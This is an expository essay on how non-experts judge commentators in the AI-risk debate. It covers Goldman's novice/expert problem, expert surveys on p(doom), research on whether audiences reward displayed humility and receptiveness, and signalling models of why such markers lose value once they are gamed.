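# Performed and gamed markers of good judgement in the public debate on AI risk

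## What markers of good judgement do people look for in AI risk commentators?

The debate on AI risk concerns how likely artificial intelligence is to cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and what governments and companies should do about it. AI researchers, company executives, philosophers, economists and journalists take part. Much of the argument is technical, and most people who follow it cannot check those parts, so they tend to judge the speakers instead. They notice whether someone describes the other side fairly, admits doubts, concedes points when they should, or puts a prediction on record. Each of these is a *marker*, an observable feature of how someone argues that an audience takes as evidence of good judgement.

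Suppose a reader listens to two machine-learning researchers. One thinks that advanced AI systems will probably escape human control and that the result could kill everyone. The other thinks this fear comes from treating software as if it were a rival species. Both have published for years and know the experiments, and each patiently explains why the other has misread them. The reader needs their help because she cannot settle the matter by reading the papers herself, but she may have to vote on it, choose where to work, or decide how worried to be.

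### The novice/expert problem

She has to choose which apparent expert to trust without being able to assess the subject herself, which philosophers call the novice/expert problem. Its best-known treatment is Goldman's *Experts* (2001). Unlike a scientist assessing a colleague, Goldman's novice has no opinions of her own about the subject, or none she would rely on. He compares her to a juror who did not see the crime but can check whether a witness was at the scene and has good eyesight. For equivalent checks on people who claim intellectual expertise, Goldman proposed five sources of evidence: the competing experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other experts' appraisals, interests and biases, and track records.

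An expert's arguments help a novice less than one would hope, because many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only someone in the field can tell whether they are true. But a novice can still follow how an exchange goes. If one expert has an answer to every piece of evidence her rival brings, and he never answers hers, the novice may infer that she knows more, even without being able to judge the answers. Goldman calls this dialectical superiority and treats it as no more than suggestive. He is even more wary of quickness and polish, which skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can show on any subject.

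Counting heads has a subtler defect. Let $X$ stand for the event that one expert believes some hypothesis $H$, and $Y$ for the event that a second expert believes it too. How far the two beliefs together should move the novice depends on this product:

$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

Suppose the first expert is twice as likely to believe $H$ if it is true as if it is false, so the left-hand fraction is 2. If the second expert is a disciple who believes whatever the first one does, the right-hand fraction is 1 and the product is still 2, and adding a thousand more disciples would not change it. The second opinion adds something only if the second expert was more likely to agree when the first was right than when he was wrong, for instance because she looked for holes in his reasoning. So a novice who counts the signatures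 under an open letter about AI, or the professors who scoff at one, needs to know how many of these people worked the question out for themselves, and she usually doesn't.

Goldman treats credentials as another kind of agreement, since people who award degrees and posts certify that a candidate has mastered what they accept. He also discusses experts' interests, citing a study of published research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. A layperson can use this information without knowing any oncology.

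Goldman thinks track records may be the best source of evidence, because a claim that only experts can assess today may be easy for anyone to check later. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. A novice can tell that someone who keeps getting such predictions right has some method, even without knowing what it is.

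*Intellectual Virtue Signaling and (Non)Expert Credibility* (Harris 2024) reports that David Matheson, another philosopher, later added to the list. He suggested looking at how well an expert fits scattered pieces of evidence into one account. He also suggested looking at her character as an inquirer, that is, whether she seriously considers opposing positions and awkward evidence, and whether she admits past mistakes. A person who never looks at alternatives is unlikely to notice that she is wrong, and a person who never admits an error will not learn much from it. A layperson also seems able to see these things for herself, although Harris thinks that relying on them is likely to mislead her.

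### Why AI risk pushes readers towards the speaker's manner

Given a choice of evidence, people might not judge commentators by their manner at all. Johnson (2022), in *An Audience-Centered Analysis of Cues*, asked Americans to rate 22 cues for deciding which of two groups of disputing scientists was more likely correct, in disputes over dark matter, dietary salt and nanotechnology. They rated the scientists' experience, the quality of their research and their credentials highest. Johnson deliberately left out cues about how individual scientists argue, so we cannot tell from the ratings where fairness or candour would have ranked. The ratings do suggest that people would like to start with the formal evidence, but such evidence is limited on AI risk.

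People with strong credentials are on both sides of the AI risk debate, so comparing credentials won't settle it. P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists figures from some well-known experts, including 0% for Yann LeCun, about 50% for Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano, and almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy. Hinton and LeCun shared a Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for closely related work.

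The disagreement extends well beyond a few famous people. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, on their beliefs about AI and their knowledge of the safety literature. The table below shows some of the answers, with average agreement in the last three columns, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
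|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Human-level AI is too far off to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

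The 43% and the 77% add up to more than 100%, so at least about a fifth of respondents must think both that the risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them. That position is coherent, but framing the debate as "doomers" against sceptics tends to hide it. The groups differ strikingly little on self-preservation drives and strikingly more on the off switch. Field still found two clusters of belief, one that AI is a controllable tool and the other that it is an uncontrollable agent.

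The survey is good evidence that informed people disagree, but it is a poor guide to how many hold each view. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% replied. Most of the pool were authors from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and Field suspects that people already interested in safety were more likely to answer. Safety researchers were about 9% of the sample, so their column is based on some ten people at most, the majority of them from the same fellowship programme that funded the study. Field published the survey in February 2025, and the share of experts who find advanced AI too distant to worry about is probably the most out-of-date result.

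Field gives readers a reason to side with whoever knows the subject better. Only 21% of the respondents said they knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is the idea, central to the argument for catastrophe, that AI systems will tend to pursue certain sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals are. Respondents who knew it less were more likely to call the risks overstated, and Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. But the correlation was weak, at −0.23, and could just as well arise because people who are already worried read the safety literature. The safety researchers were also less familiar with some of the harder ideas in ordinary machine learning, so readers would first have to decide which subject a commentator needs to know.

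Reading arguments did little to close the gap either. Field gave each participant one of four short texts and found no clear difference in their effects on opinion. Three of the texts were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a news article that avoided the topic of catastrophe. Only 87 people reached the last third of the survey, so each text had about twenty readers, and the test could have detected only a large effect.

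Readers cannot check a forecast of extinction from AI by waiting for the outcome, as Goldman's eclipse watchers can with an eclipse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that P(doom) has no standard method behind it and that the scenarios it covers have never occurred. If extinction happened, nobody would be left to credit a forecaster who had put the chance at 90%, and a forecaster who said 0% can never be proved right, because extinction could still happen later. Both can build up a record on smaller questions, such as what AI systems will be able to do by some date, but readers must then decide how relevant that record is to forecasting extinction.

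Finally, nearly every commentator has an interest that could bias them. AI companies employ many of the best-informed speakers. Safety researchers depend on funders who think the danger is real. Professors who have spent a career on a method have reasons to think well of it, and commentators of every persuasion need an audience. In Field's table, safety researchers are the most worried about catastrophe and industry people are the most likely to call the danger overstated. Bias would produce this pattern, but so would worried people choosing to go into safety work. Goldman allows a novice to prefer the less compromised of two experts when the difference between them is clear, but in this debate it often isn't.

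*Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2012), by the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, argues that ordinary citizens can reliably judge whether trustworthy experts have reached a consensus, using global warming as its example. Experts have reached no such consensus on AI catastrophe. A reader who has worked through the list and still finds two people credible can only do something like what Matheson recommended and watch how they behave when they argue.

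### Four markers

Four markers come up again and again when people praise or criticise commentators on AI risk, whichever side the commentators are on.

*Steelmanning* is answering the strongest version of an opposing argument, even if the opponent didn't give it. Someone who doubts AI catastrophe steelmans if she addresses instrumental convergence, which doesn't involve hatred, rather than the easier target that machines will come to hate us. Someone who warns of catastrophe can do it by looking for and answering the best reason to think modern AI systems will stay controllable, instead of picking on a critic who has never used one. Genuine steelmanning would show that the speaker knows the best case against her view and has tested her view against it.

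*Stated uncertainty* ranges from "I might be wrong about this" to a P(doom) of 15%. If it is real, the speaker's confidence rises and falls with her evidence. Over many forecasts she would also be calibrated, meaning that events she gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time.

*Concessions* are points a speaker grants to the other side, or admissions that she was wrong before. People give them weight because they seem to put her at a disadvantage. A genuine concession would show that she follows evidence even when it goes against her, and it should affect her conclusion, her confidence or her recommendations.

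*Predictions* are claims about the future that events could show to be wrong. A person who makes them sincerely has a view definite enough to rule some things out, and is willing to let others find out whether it is right. Predictions also form a person's track record, so they are the only marker of the four that contributes directly to Goldman's fifth source.

If genuine, these markers could help people judge how a speaker reached her view, and so give them a reason to lean towards it when they have nothing better to go on. They would not prove her right, because a careful person can still be wrong about AI.

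### Performing a marker

A person performs a marker of good judgement when she displays it, knowingly or not, without the thinking that audiences take it to indicate. For example, a writer might end every essay by saying she could be badly mistaken, even though she would have written the rest of the essay the same way if she were certain. When audiences reward a marker, they give people a reason to perform it. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure tends to lose its value once people aim at it.

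Philosophers have also studied the motive behind this behaviour. An epistemic virtue is a trait that helps a person reach true beliefs, such as open-mindedness, humility or care with evidence. Epistemic virtue signalling is acting so as to be seen as having such traits. Saint-Croix (2025), in *Epistemic Virtue Signaling and the Double Bind of Testimonial Injustice*, distinguishes it from a mere signal of virtue. Working at a soup kitchen may be a sign of kindness even if the person never thinks about how it looks, and a scrupulous footnote may be a sign of care in the same way. One of Saint-Croix's examples of epistemic virtue signalling is the speaker who opens with "I used to be a skeptic, but..." and then relates the evidence that changed her mind. The line is common in stories of the paranormal, and it works because it presents the speaker as someone who responds to evidence. People who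 have changed their minds about AI risk, in either direction, use it too.

Levy (2023), in *Intellectual Virtue Signalling*, describes the "instant expert", who wrote long threads on epidemiology in 2020 and on Russian military doctrine in 2022. Signals of intellectual virtue tend to be longer than signals of moral virtue, such as lawn-sign slogans, because a complicated argument can display intelligence that a slogan could only assert. Levy grants that instant experts are often bright and sometimes have real insights, but he objects that they take attention away from people who know the subject. He also argues that competition for followers pushes them towards contrarian opinions, which are less likely to be true.

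Levy offers a heuristic for spotting them. Suspicion should rise when someone has a history of commenting quickly and at length on one difficult, fashionable topic after another, or takes the contrarian side on unrelated issues. It should fall if her expertise plausibly bears on the topic. Levy acknowledges that this heuristic will miss many cases and cannot give much confidence about any one person.

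The heuristic partly works for AI risk. It flags pundits who turned to AI after commenting on the pandemic and the war, whether they predict catastrophe or dismiss it, and it rightly doesn't flag a researcher who has defended one unpopular view of AI for twenty years. But the word "contrarian" presupposes a mainstream. In one sample from the field, 77% want researchers to be concerned about catastrophe and 43% call the danger overstated, so each camp can describe itself as the brave minority, and both do. Relevant expertise is also hard to define, since an economist, a security specialist and a philosopher of mind can each claim expertise on part of the question.

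Levy expects signallers to advertise quickness, courage and independence, and he doubts that humility will often win them attention. But three of the four markers above are largely displays of humility or fairness, so if he is right about audiences in general, hardly anyone should bother to perform them. Saint-Croix's account avoids this problem because it holds that people signal whatever their own reference network, the people whose opinion matters to them, regards as good thinking. Members of an anti-vaccine group may signal distrust of official science, while people writing for readers who admire hedged probabilities and fair summaries of opponents will offer those. Confident and modest threads can therefore both be bids for status with different audiences.

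### Motives and texts

Philosophers have given at least three answers to how much a person must want recognition before her behaviour counts as signalling. Suppose an AI researcher who thinks the danger is small posts a long and generous account of the case for worry. Justin Tosi and Brandon Warmke, who wrote about moral grandstanding, would ask whether she would be disappointed if nobody admired her for it. Westra, in *Virtue signaling and moral progress*, sets a higher bar, on which the wish to contribute sincerely is at best secondary, so she must care more about looking fair than about informing anyone. The third test is whether she would have posted at all without the wish for recognition.

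The tests can give different results for the same post. Harris points out that disappointment depends on expectation as well as desire. Someone who buys a lottery ticket can badly want to win without being disappointed when she loses, and a researcher writing for a hostile crowd may want its respect without expecting any. Levy rejects the disappointment test because it would catch almost everyone, including most people who contribute something valuable. Saint-Croix argues that the motive need not be dominant or even conscious, and that it does not imply insincerity. Harris stays neutral between the three. A reader cannot apply any of these tests, since each depends on what the researcher would have felt or done in circumstances that never arose.

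Readers don't need to know a writer's motive to judge whether a marker reflects real thinking. Suppose a writer gives a generous account of the opposing case after really studying it, and also hopes to be admired for it. By some tests she is signalling, but she isn't performing, because she has done the thinking. Another writer types "I'm very uncertain here" out of habit, having picked up the phrase from forums she reads. She isn't seeking status or deceiving anyone, but the marker is still empty. A third writer may add the same phrase because he has noticed that hedged posts are better received. His motive is worse than hers, but readers learn equally little about how either of them thinks.

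Guessing at motives creates its own problems. Westra notes that virtue signalling is hard to establish because it depends on inner motives, which invites false accusations that people can use to silence legitimate concerns. Flowerree and Satta, in *Virtue Signaling and Moral Discourse*, suspect that judging others to be virtue signallers does more harm than the signalling itself. In the AI debate, anyone can quickly accuse worried commentators of advertising their foresight or unworried ones of advertising their good sense, and nobody can refute the accusation.

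A text, by contrast, stays the same while people examine it. If a writer grants that her opponents are right about how little anyone knows, then repeats her earlier probability and demands, any reader can see that the admission changed nothing and ask her why.

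## Do audiences reward these markers?

Performing a marker is worth the trouble only if audiences respond to it. Levy doubts that humility wins much attention, but many commentators care more about being trusted and believed about AI than about getting attention. Psychologists and communication researchers have run experiments on both trust and belief. They usually write two or three versions of a text, one humbler or fairer than the others, and compare how people rate the speaker and her claims.

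The experiments cover stated uncertainty, concessions and the treatment of opposing arguments, but not predictions. They deal with subjects such as medicine, psychology, climate and consumer products, so applying their findings to AI risk is an extrapolation.

### Humble scientists

In *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists*, Koetke, Schumann and colleagues (2025) report five studies with 2,034 American participants. They preregistered all five, filing their plans in advance. They define intellectual humility as the awareness that one's knowledge and beliefs might be limited or wrong.

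In their first study, a survey of 298 people, those who saw scientists in general as humbler also tended to trust them more (a correlation of 0.62) and to accept the science on climate change, vaccines and genetically modified food (0.43 to 0.49). The survey cannot show which came first, because people who already trust scientists may credit them with humility and other virtues as a result.

The next three studies were experiments. In study 2, 317 people read an article about Susan Moore, an invented researcher testing treatments for long COVID. In one version a colleague said she was "not afraid to admit when she doesn't yet know something", and in another that she was "not afraid to assert what she knows". A third version didn't describe her character. On a seven-point scale, readers rated Moore's trustworthiness at 6.43 in the humble version, 6.17 in the neutral version and 5.62 in the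 assertive version. The assertive version clearly scored lower than the neutral one, but the difference between the humble and neutral versions was small enough to be due to chance.

Study 3 did find a gain from humility. Its 369 participants read about a psychologist who studied conversations across political divides, and they rated the humble version at 6.46, the neutral one at 5.98 and the arrogant one at 5.33. In study 4, 371 participants read about a climate scientist who recommended eating more plants, this time with no neutral version. They rated the humble scientist at 6.28 and the arrogant one at 5.30. When Koetke and colleagues offered information about changing diet, 36% of those who had read about the humble scientist took it, against 21% of those who had read about the arrogant one. The scientist's gender (in study 3) and race (in study 4) made no detectable difference.

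Readers trusted a humble scientist more but were not much more persuaded by her. In studies 3 and 4, the version people read accounted for about 20% of the variation in how trustworthy they found the scientist, but only about 2% of the variation in whether they believed her findings.

In all three experiments, readers learned about the scientist's humility from a colleague who would have seen her habits. That is closer to a reputation than to a display, whereas a commentator who writes "I may be wrong" is vouching for her own humility.

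Koetke and colleagues tested that situation in study 5. They asked specialists how a scientist might convey humility, and turned the answers into interviews with a scientist who recommended taking a break from social media. In one interview she showed personal humility, for instance by admitting that her predictions had been wrong. In another she described the limits of her methods, and in a third the limits of her results. The 679 participants, matched to the US census, each read one of these or a neutral interview. The table shows their average ratings.

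| Interview | Perceived humility | Trust in the scientist | Belief in the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3.70 | 6.05 | 5.39 |
| Personal humility | 3.97 | 6.17 | 5.32 |
| Limits of the methods | 3.82 | 6.15 | 5.02 |
| Limits of the results | 3.93 | 6.28 | 4.89 |

The scientist seemed humbler when she expressed personal humility or acknowledged the limits of her results, but acknowledging the limits of her methods did not reliably have that effect. None of the three reliably raised trust, perhaps because it was already above six out of seven. Participants who saw her as humbler also trusted her more, and Koetke and colleagues estimate an indirect gain in trust through perceived humility. But the link between perceived humility and trust is a correlation, with the same weakness as the one in their survey.

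The differences in belief are clearer. Personal humility, where the scientist admitted past mistakes, left belief about the same, but both kinds of stated limits on her current evidence lowered it by between a third and half a point. That drop was reasonable, because someone who learns that a result may not generalise ought to believe it less. But these results suggest that an AI researcher who wants readers to accept her estimate of the danger, whether high or low, does better to write "I've been wrong about AI before" than to explain that her estimate relies on an experiment that may not carry over to larger systems, even though the explanation would help readers more.

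### Self-criticism and promises to improve

*No harm in being self-corrective* (Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer, 2021) tested how German-speaking readers respond to admissions of error, in two preregistered studies with 702 participants. In the first, 337 people read an interview with "Dr. Romberg", an invented psychologist, about an old study of his. He said either that the study had weaknesses and he now doubted its findings, or that it had no weaknesses and he didn't doubt them. The interviewer then asked about reforms such as making data public, and Romberg promised to adopt many, some or none of them.

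Self-criticism made Romberg seem more honest and well-meaning, but it did not make his future research more credible. Promising reform made it much more credible. On a six-point scale, credibility averaged about 2.9 when he refused to reform and 4.2 or more when he promised to. Promising "some" reforms worked as well as promising "many". Readers may have missed the difference, since the two promises differed by only a few words, but either promise raised his credibility even though he gave no details.

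Readers did not treat Romberg's promises of reform as "cheap talk" when he had just called his old study free of weaknesses, though Altenmüller and colleagues had considered that they might. He scored 4.26 for promising some reforms and 4.22 for promising many, compared with 4.18 and 4.32 when he had criticised the study. In every version, he had not yet changed anything about his research.

The first study had no neutral version, so it couldn't show whether self-criticism helps or denying all doubt hurts. The second study included one. "Dr Kugler" averaged 4.28 for credibility when he called his earlier findings preliminary, 3.63 when he called them definite and 4.24 when he did neither. Self-criticism therefore barely raised his credibility, while denying doubt lowered it considerably. In a separate interview, "Dr Ecker" scored 4.31 if he promised reforms, 3.76 if he was undecided and 3.46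 if he refused, so the promise did raise his score.

Readers in these experiments seem to punish arrogance more reliably than they reward modesty. Koetke and colleagues suggest this is because people assume scientists are fairly humble and react when one turns out not to be. If so, a scientist who adds a sentence of self-doubt only confirms what her readers already assumed.

AI commentators may not get the same benefit of the doubt. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 99%, or who calls the whole idea ridiculous, probably seems arrogant to many readers from the start. A show of doubt might help her more than it helped Dr Kugler, because she makes a worse first impression. These experiments don't test that guess.

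### Answering an objection or leaving it open

Suppose a writer who thinks AI risk is small admits that nobody fully understands how large AI models produce their answers. She could reply that doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, or she could leave the objection unanswered because she has no reply she believes. A writer who expects catastrophe has the same choice when she admits that earlier predictions of technological doom failed.

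Persuasion researchers have for decades studied the choice between one-sided messages, which ignore the case against them, and two-sided messages, which mention it, with or without a rebuttal. In a 1999 meta-analysis of the experiments, the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe compared each kind of two-sided message with one-sided ones, and treated advertising separately.

| Message, compared with a one-sided one | Credibility | Persuasiveness |
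|---|---|---|
| Objection answered, outside advertising | higher | higher |
| Objection left open, outside advertising | no clear difference | lower |
| Objection answered, advertising (few studies) | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Objection left open, advertising | higher | no clear difference |

O'Keefe's *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) reports average effects on persuasion across studies that include advertising. Compared with not mentioning an objection, raising and answering it had a correlation of 0.08 with persuasion across 42 studies, while raising it without answering it had a correlation of −0.05 across 65. An earlier review, *Meta‐analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one‐sided and two‐sided messages*, ranked the three kinds of message in the same order, as did *Testing a model of message sidedness*, an experiment with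 17 different messages. In *The impact of refutation on credibility*, 853 teenagers read messages against binge drinking and marijuana. They found the messages and their source more credible when objections were answered than when they were left unanswered, although the effect depended on the issue and the tone.

A speaker who answers every objection she raises concedes nothing, unlike one who leaves an objection open because she can't answer it. Outside advertising, audiences find a speaker more credible and agree with her more when she answers the objections she raises. If she leaves one open, they agree with her somewhat less and give her no clear credit for candour. Audiences may therefore reward speakers who only appear to concede something and penalise those who make real concessions.

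O'Keefe is more optimistic. He thinks responsible arguers should defend their views against objections, so an audience that rewards rebuttals is rewarding good conduct, and he regards merely mentioning an objection as something close to dodging it. That seems right when a good answer exists, but on AI risk there often isn't one, and then the honest course is to leave the objection open. It is also fair that the audience then agrees less, because it has just heard a reason to disagree. It is harder to justify how little credit audiences give for candour, though a result of "no clear difference" doesn't prove that they give none.

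A bad rebuttal may backfire if readers can tell that it is bad. O'Keefe reports that people who think harder about a message respond more to the quality of its arguments, which should protect them from feeble answers, provided they can recognise them. Readers can probably see that aspirin is a weak comparison for a system that writes its own software. An answer that cites a technical result about the inner workings of AI models is harder for them to judge, because they face Goldman's problem again.

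### How large the rewards are

In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (2021), O'Keefe and Hoeken reviewed 1,149 studies, with 280,591 participants, of 30 choices a persuader can make, such as whether to tell a story or give statistics. The typical difference between the better and the worse option was a correlation of about 0.10. They compare this to a three-point difference on a persuasiveness score scaled like IQ, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. By the same conversion, raising an objection and answering it gains about two and a half points, while raising it without answering it loses about one and a half.

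When O'Keefe and Hoeken combined both kinds of two-sided message, the average effect was −0.002, or practically nothing. Their prediction interval, the range in which the result of a new study would probably fall, ran from −0.28 to 0.27, so the next two-sided message could do noticeably better or worse than a one-sided one. Some of that spread comes from mixing messages that answer objections with messages that leave them open, but when O'Keefe and Hoeken split the studies by one feature of the message or audience, 90 of the 93 resulting intervals still included both gains and losses.

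Only two of the 30 choices, giving more evidence and "disrupt-then-reframe", had intervals entirely above zero. Disrupt-then-reframe is a sales technique in which the seller briefly confuses the customer and then restates the offer as a bargain. Strong arguments beat weak ones by 0.19 on average, more than twice the gain from answering an objection.

These numbers are reason to doubt that a fair paragraph about the other side will win over a particular audience, but the incentive to write one remains. O'Keefe and Hoeken note that small effects can matter over time and at scale, and a commentator who publishes every week for years can notice which habits audiences like. Their review also covers only persuasion. Koetke and colleagues found much larger differences in how much people trusted humble and arrogant scientists, so a speaker who displays humility should expect it to help her reputation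 more than her conclusions.

### Would people respond the same way on AI risk?

The scientists in these experiments had no opponents waiting to use their words against them. If an AI researcher admits that she has been wrong before, an opponent may quote the admission for years. The finding from study 5 that personal humility carries no penalty is therefore the one least likely to hold in a public dispute. The penalty for claiming to have no doubts seems more likely to hold, because it appeared in both research programmes and on several topics.

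The audiences were also unusually friendly. Koetke and colleagues recruited people who had signed up for academic research, and they acknowledge that such people may think well of science. In their survey, conservatives rated scientists as less humble than liberals did (3.15 versus 3.74). Altenmüller and colleagues recruited through mailing lists and social networks, and most participants in their second study were students. People who already think that AI safety researchers are a cult, or that AI companies routinely lie, may see modest statements from them as a trick.

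Audiences can stop rewarding a marker of good judgement if they suspect it is performed. *The relationship between trust and humility* (Swain, Bates and colleagues, 2026) reviews 56 works, many of them about leaders and their staff, and concludes that humility generally encourages trust but that the relationship is complicated. It cites research in which followers may come to see a leader as a hypocrite if they think the leader is using humility to manage impressions.

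Field's small test on AI experts, described above, doesn't settle whether audiences reward these markers, because it compared different texts rather than a humble and a confident version of the same one. A better test would give participants one argument about AI risk, for or against, and vary only whether the writer answers the main objection, leaves it open or never mentions it. It would also show some participants a reply from an opponent who uses whatever the writer admitted.

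### A recipe for sounding open-minded

Even a small reward can make a performance worthwhile if the performance takes little effort. The best evidence on the effort required comes from *Conversational receptiveness* (2020). Yeomans, Minson and colleagues trained an algorithm to recognise the language that makes people seem willing to engage thoughtfully with opposing views. When they tested it on government executives discussing contentious policies, the executives whom the algorithm and their discussion partners rated as more receptive also struck people as better teammates and advisers. The executives' ratings of their own receptiveness did not predict this. On Wikipedia, editors who wrote more receptive posts were less likely to attract personal attacks from editors who disagreed with them.

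Yeomans and colleagues then turned the algorithm's results into a short "receptiveness recipe" and gave it to writers. When writers followed it, readers found their messages more persuasive and were keener to work with them.

Journals have retracted other papers by one of the five authors, Francesca Gino, over doubts about their data. Some of her co-authors responded by setting up Many Co-Authors, a review of their joint work described in Behavioral Scientist's *Amid Uncertainty About Francesca Gino’s Research*. The organisers asked all 143 of her co-authors where the data in their joint papers came from. They publish the answers without vetting them, so even a reassuring entry is only a co-author's word. A follow-up without Gino, *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict*, provides better support. It had 17,184 participants across its studies,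 and in its preregistered experiments receptive language again improved what political opponents thought of each other. The finding that the recipe makes messages more persuasive comes from the 2020 paper, so it deserves more caution.

The follow-up also lists the weight of each kind of wording in an updated algorithm. Phrases of agreement and acknowledgement, such as "I agree" and "I understand", have weights of about 0.26. Hedges and signs of subjectivity, such as "maybe" and "I think", have weights of only about 0.04. Negations such as "never" and the words "just" and "only" count against the writer.

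Julia Minson (2026), in *Ways to keep talking — and maybe find way forward — amid riven times*, an excerpt from her book on disagreement, teaches a recipe called H.E.A.R.: hedge your claims, emphasise agreement, acknowledge other perspectives, and reframe to the positive. She stresses that emphasising agreement does not mean changing your mind or compromising. In one of her examples, a speaker turning down a request for better cabinet hardware first restates in some detail why quality matters to the other person, then says there is no budget for it, as he would have done anyway. In a debate about evidence, acknowledging the other side's view in this way would be a token concession.

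Minson's advice seems good for her purpose, which is to keep people who disagree talking to each other. But it makes the words less useful to an audience trying to work out who has thought carefully. When people worry that hedging will make them sound less certain than they are, she replies that the point is to show engagement with the other person's view. A hedge added out of courtesy doesn't show readers how confident the writer is. Minson also suggests avoiding "because" and "therefore", which can sound condescending, but readers of an argument about AI risk need those words to see which claims support which. Dropping them would hardly make a writer seem more receptive anyway, since reasoning words had a weight of only −0.004 in the follow-up.

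After experimenters described the markers of receptiveness and gave a few examples of each, participants could easily use them in arguments about vaccines, affirmative action and terrorism. People do worse without this instruction. According to slides on this research from the Harvard Kennedy School, participants who were simply told to sound receptive used politeness and formality, which are the wrong cues. The skill was therefore uncommon until researchers explained it.

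Participants were randomly assigned to receive the recipe, so the trained writers were on average no more open-minded than the others at the start. Their opponents still saw them as more trustworthy and more objective. This is strong evidence that people can show signs of open-mindedness without first being open-minded.

Practising these markers might still make people more open-minded. Minson insists that acknowledging a view means restating it in one's own words, which is hard to do well without understanding it. Someone who does this every day could come to take her opponents more seriously. There is a hint of this in the follow-up, where the opponents of trained writers became more receptive in their own replies, partly by using phrases that the trained writers had not used. The researchers see this as a deeper shift than mimicry, but they inferred it from people's language. To find out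 whether anyone had become more open-minded, they would have to test whether good evidence now changed people's minds more easily.

A writer who only wants to appear receptive can use a free software function, *receptiveness*, which scores any text with a single command. She can check a draft before posting it and soften it until the score goes up, or ask a language model to soften it for her.

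## Why does a marker tell less once it is rewarded?

If many commentators on AI risk start polishing their drafts in this way, readers will see more markers of good judgement, but each one will be weaker evidence that a commentator has thought carefully. How much weaker depends on how many careful speakers and how many careless ones show the marker. An example with invented figures illustrates this.

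Suppose half of 1,000 speakers are careful. At first, 80% of the careful speakers and 20% of the careless ones steelman their opponents. The likelihood ratio, which is how much more often a marker appears among careful speakers than among careless ones, is 80/20, or 4. Of the 500 people who steelman, 400 are careful, so a reader who knows nothing else about a speaker should raise her estimate of the chance that he is careful from 50% to 80% when he steelmans.

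Speakers then learn that audiences like steelmanning, and the rates rise to 95% among careful speakers and 85% among careless ones. Now 475 careful speakers and 425 careless ones steelman. The likelihood ratio has dropped to about 1.1, so seeing a speaker steelman should raise the reader's estimate that the speaker is careful only to 53%.

Leaving the marker out still counts against a speaker almost as much as it did before the imitation. Before the imitation, 500 speakers didn't steelman and 100 of them were careful, so leaving the marker out lowered the chance that a speaker was careful to 20%. Afterwards, only 100 speakers don't steelman and 25 of them are careful, so the chance is 25%. Including the marker has become nearly worthless as evidence because careful and careless speakers now do it at nearly the same rate, but careless speakers are still three times as likely to leave it out.

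That doesn't help readers much, since hardly anyone leaves the marker out any more. A reader who sorted all 1,000 speakers by this marker alone would have judged 800 of them correctly before the imitation, but only 550 after it. Speakers are now expected to display the marker. A researcher with good reasons for a confident view of AI, whether alarming or reassuring, will look careless if she doesn't hedge it while all her rivals hedge by habit. In the experiments described above, readers punished arrogance more reliably than they rewarded modesty, which is roughly how they should respond if nearly everyone displays modesty.

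All this assumes that careful speakers show the marker at least slightly more often than careless ones. Harris doubts this, because he thinks non-experts often put on better displays of intellectual virtue than real experts do. Someone defending a flat Earth can rehearse replies to the few standard proofs that it is round, while the scientist opposite him can't prepare for an endless supply of bad arguments. If 95% of careless speakers and only 85% of careful ones showed a marker, seeing it would lower the chance that a speaker is careful from 50% to 47%, and not seeing it would raise the chance to 75%. Harris gives no rates for any real marker, so these figures only illustrate a possibility.

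### When careless speakers find it worth copying

Careless speakers copy a marker when they gain by it. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) worked out when this happens, using the example of education. Employers can see an applicant's schooling before they hire her, but not how productive she will be. In Spence's numerical case, workers in one group are worth 1 to an employer and workers in the other are worth 2. An amount $y$ of education costs a less productive worker $y$ and a more productive worker $y/2$, and it makes neither better at the job.

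Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least $y^*$ of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive group will choose no education if $2 - y^* < 1$, and the more productive group will choose $y^*$ if $2 - y^*/2 > 1$. Both conditions hold when $1 < y^* < 2$. Anywhere in that range, education separates the two groups perfectly, even though it has taught them nothing useful.

The same reasoning applies to markers. If displaying one brings a reward $R$, such as trust or followers, it separates careful from careless speakers only while

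$$\text{cost to a careful speaker} < R < \text{cost to a careless speaker}$$

Suppose steelmanning takes a careful speaker 4 units of effort, because she has already read most of the opposing case, and a careless speaker 12, because he would start from nothing. The table shows what happens under these and other invented values.

| Reward | Cost to a careful speaker | Cost to a careless speaker | Who displays the marker |
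|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 12 | Careful speakers only |
| 15 | 4 | 12 | Everyone |
| 10 | 4 | 5 | Everyone |
| 10 | 12 | 12 | Nobody |

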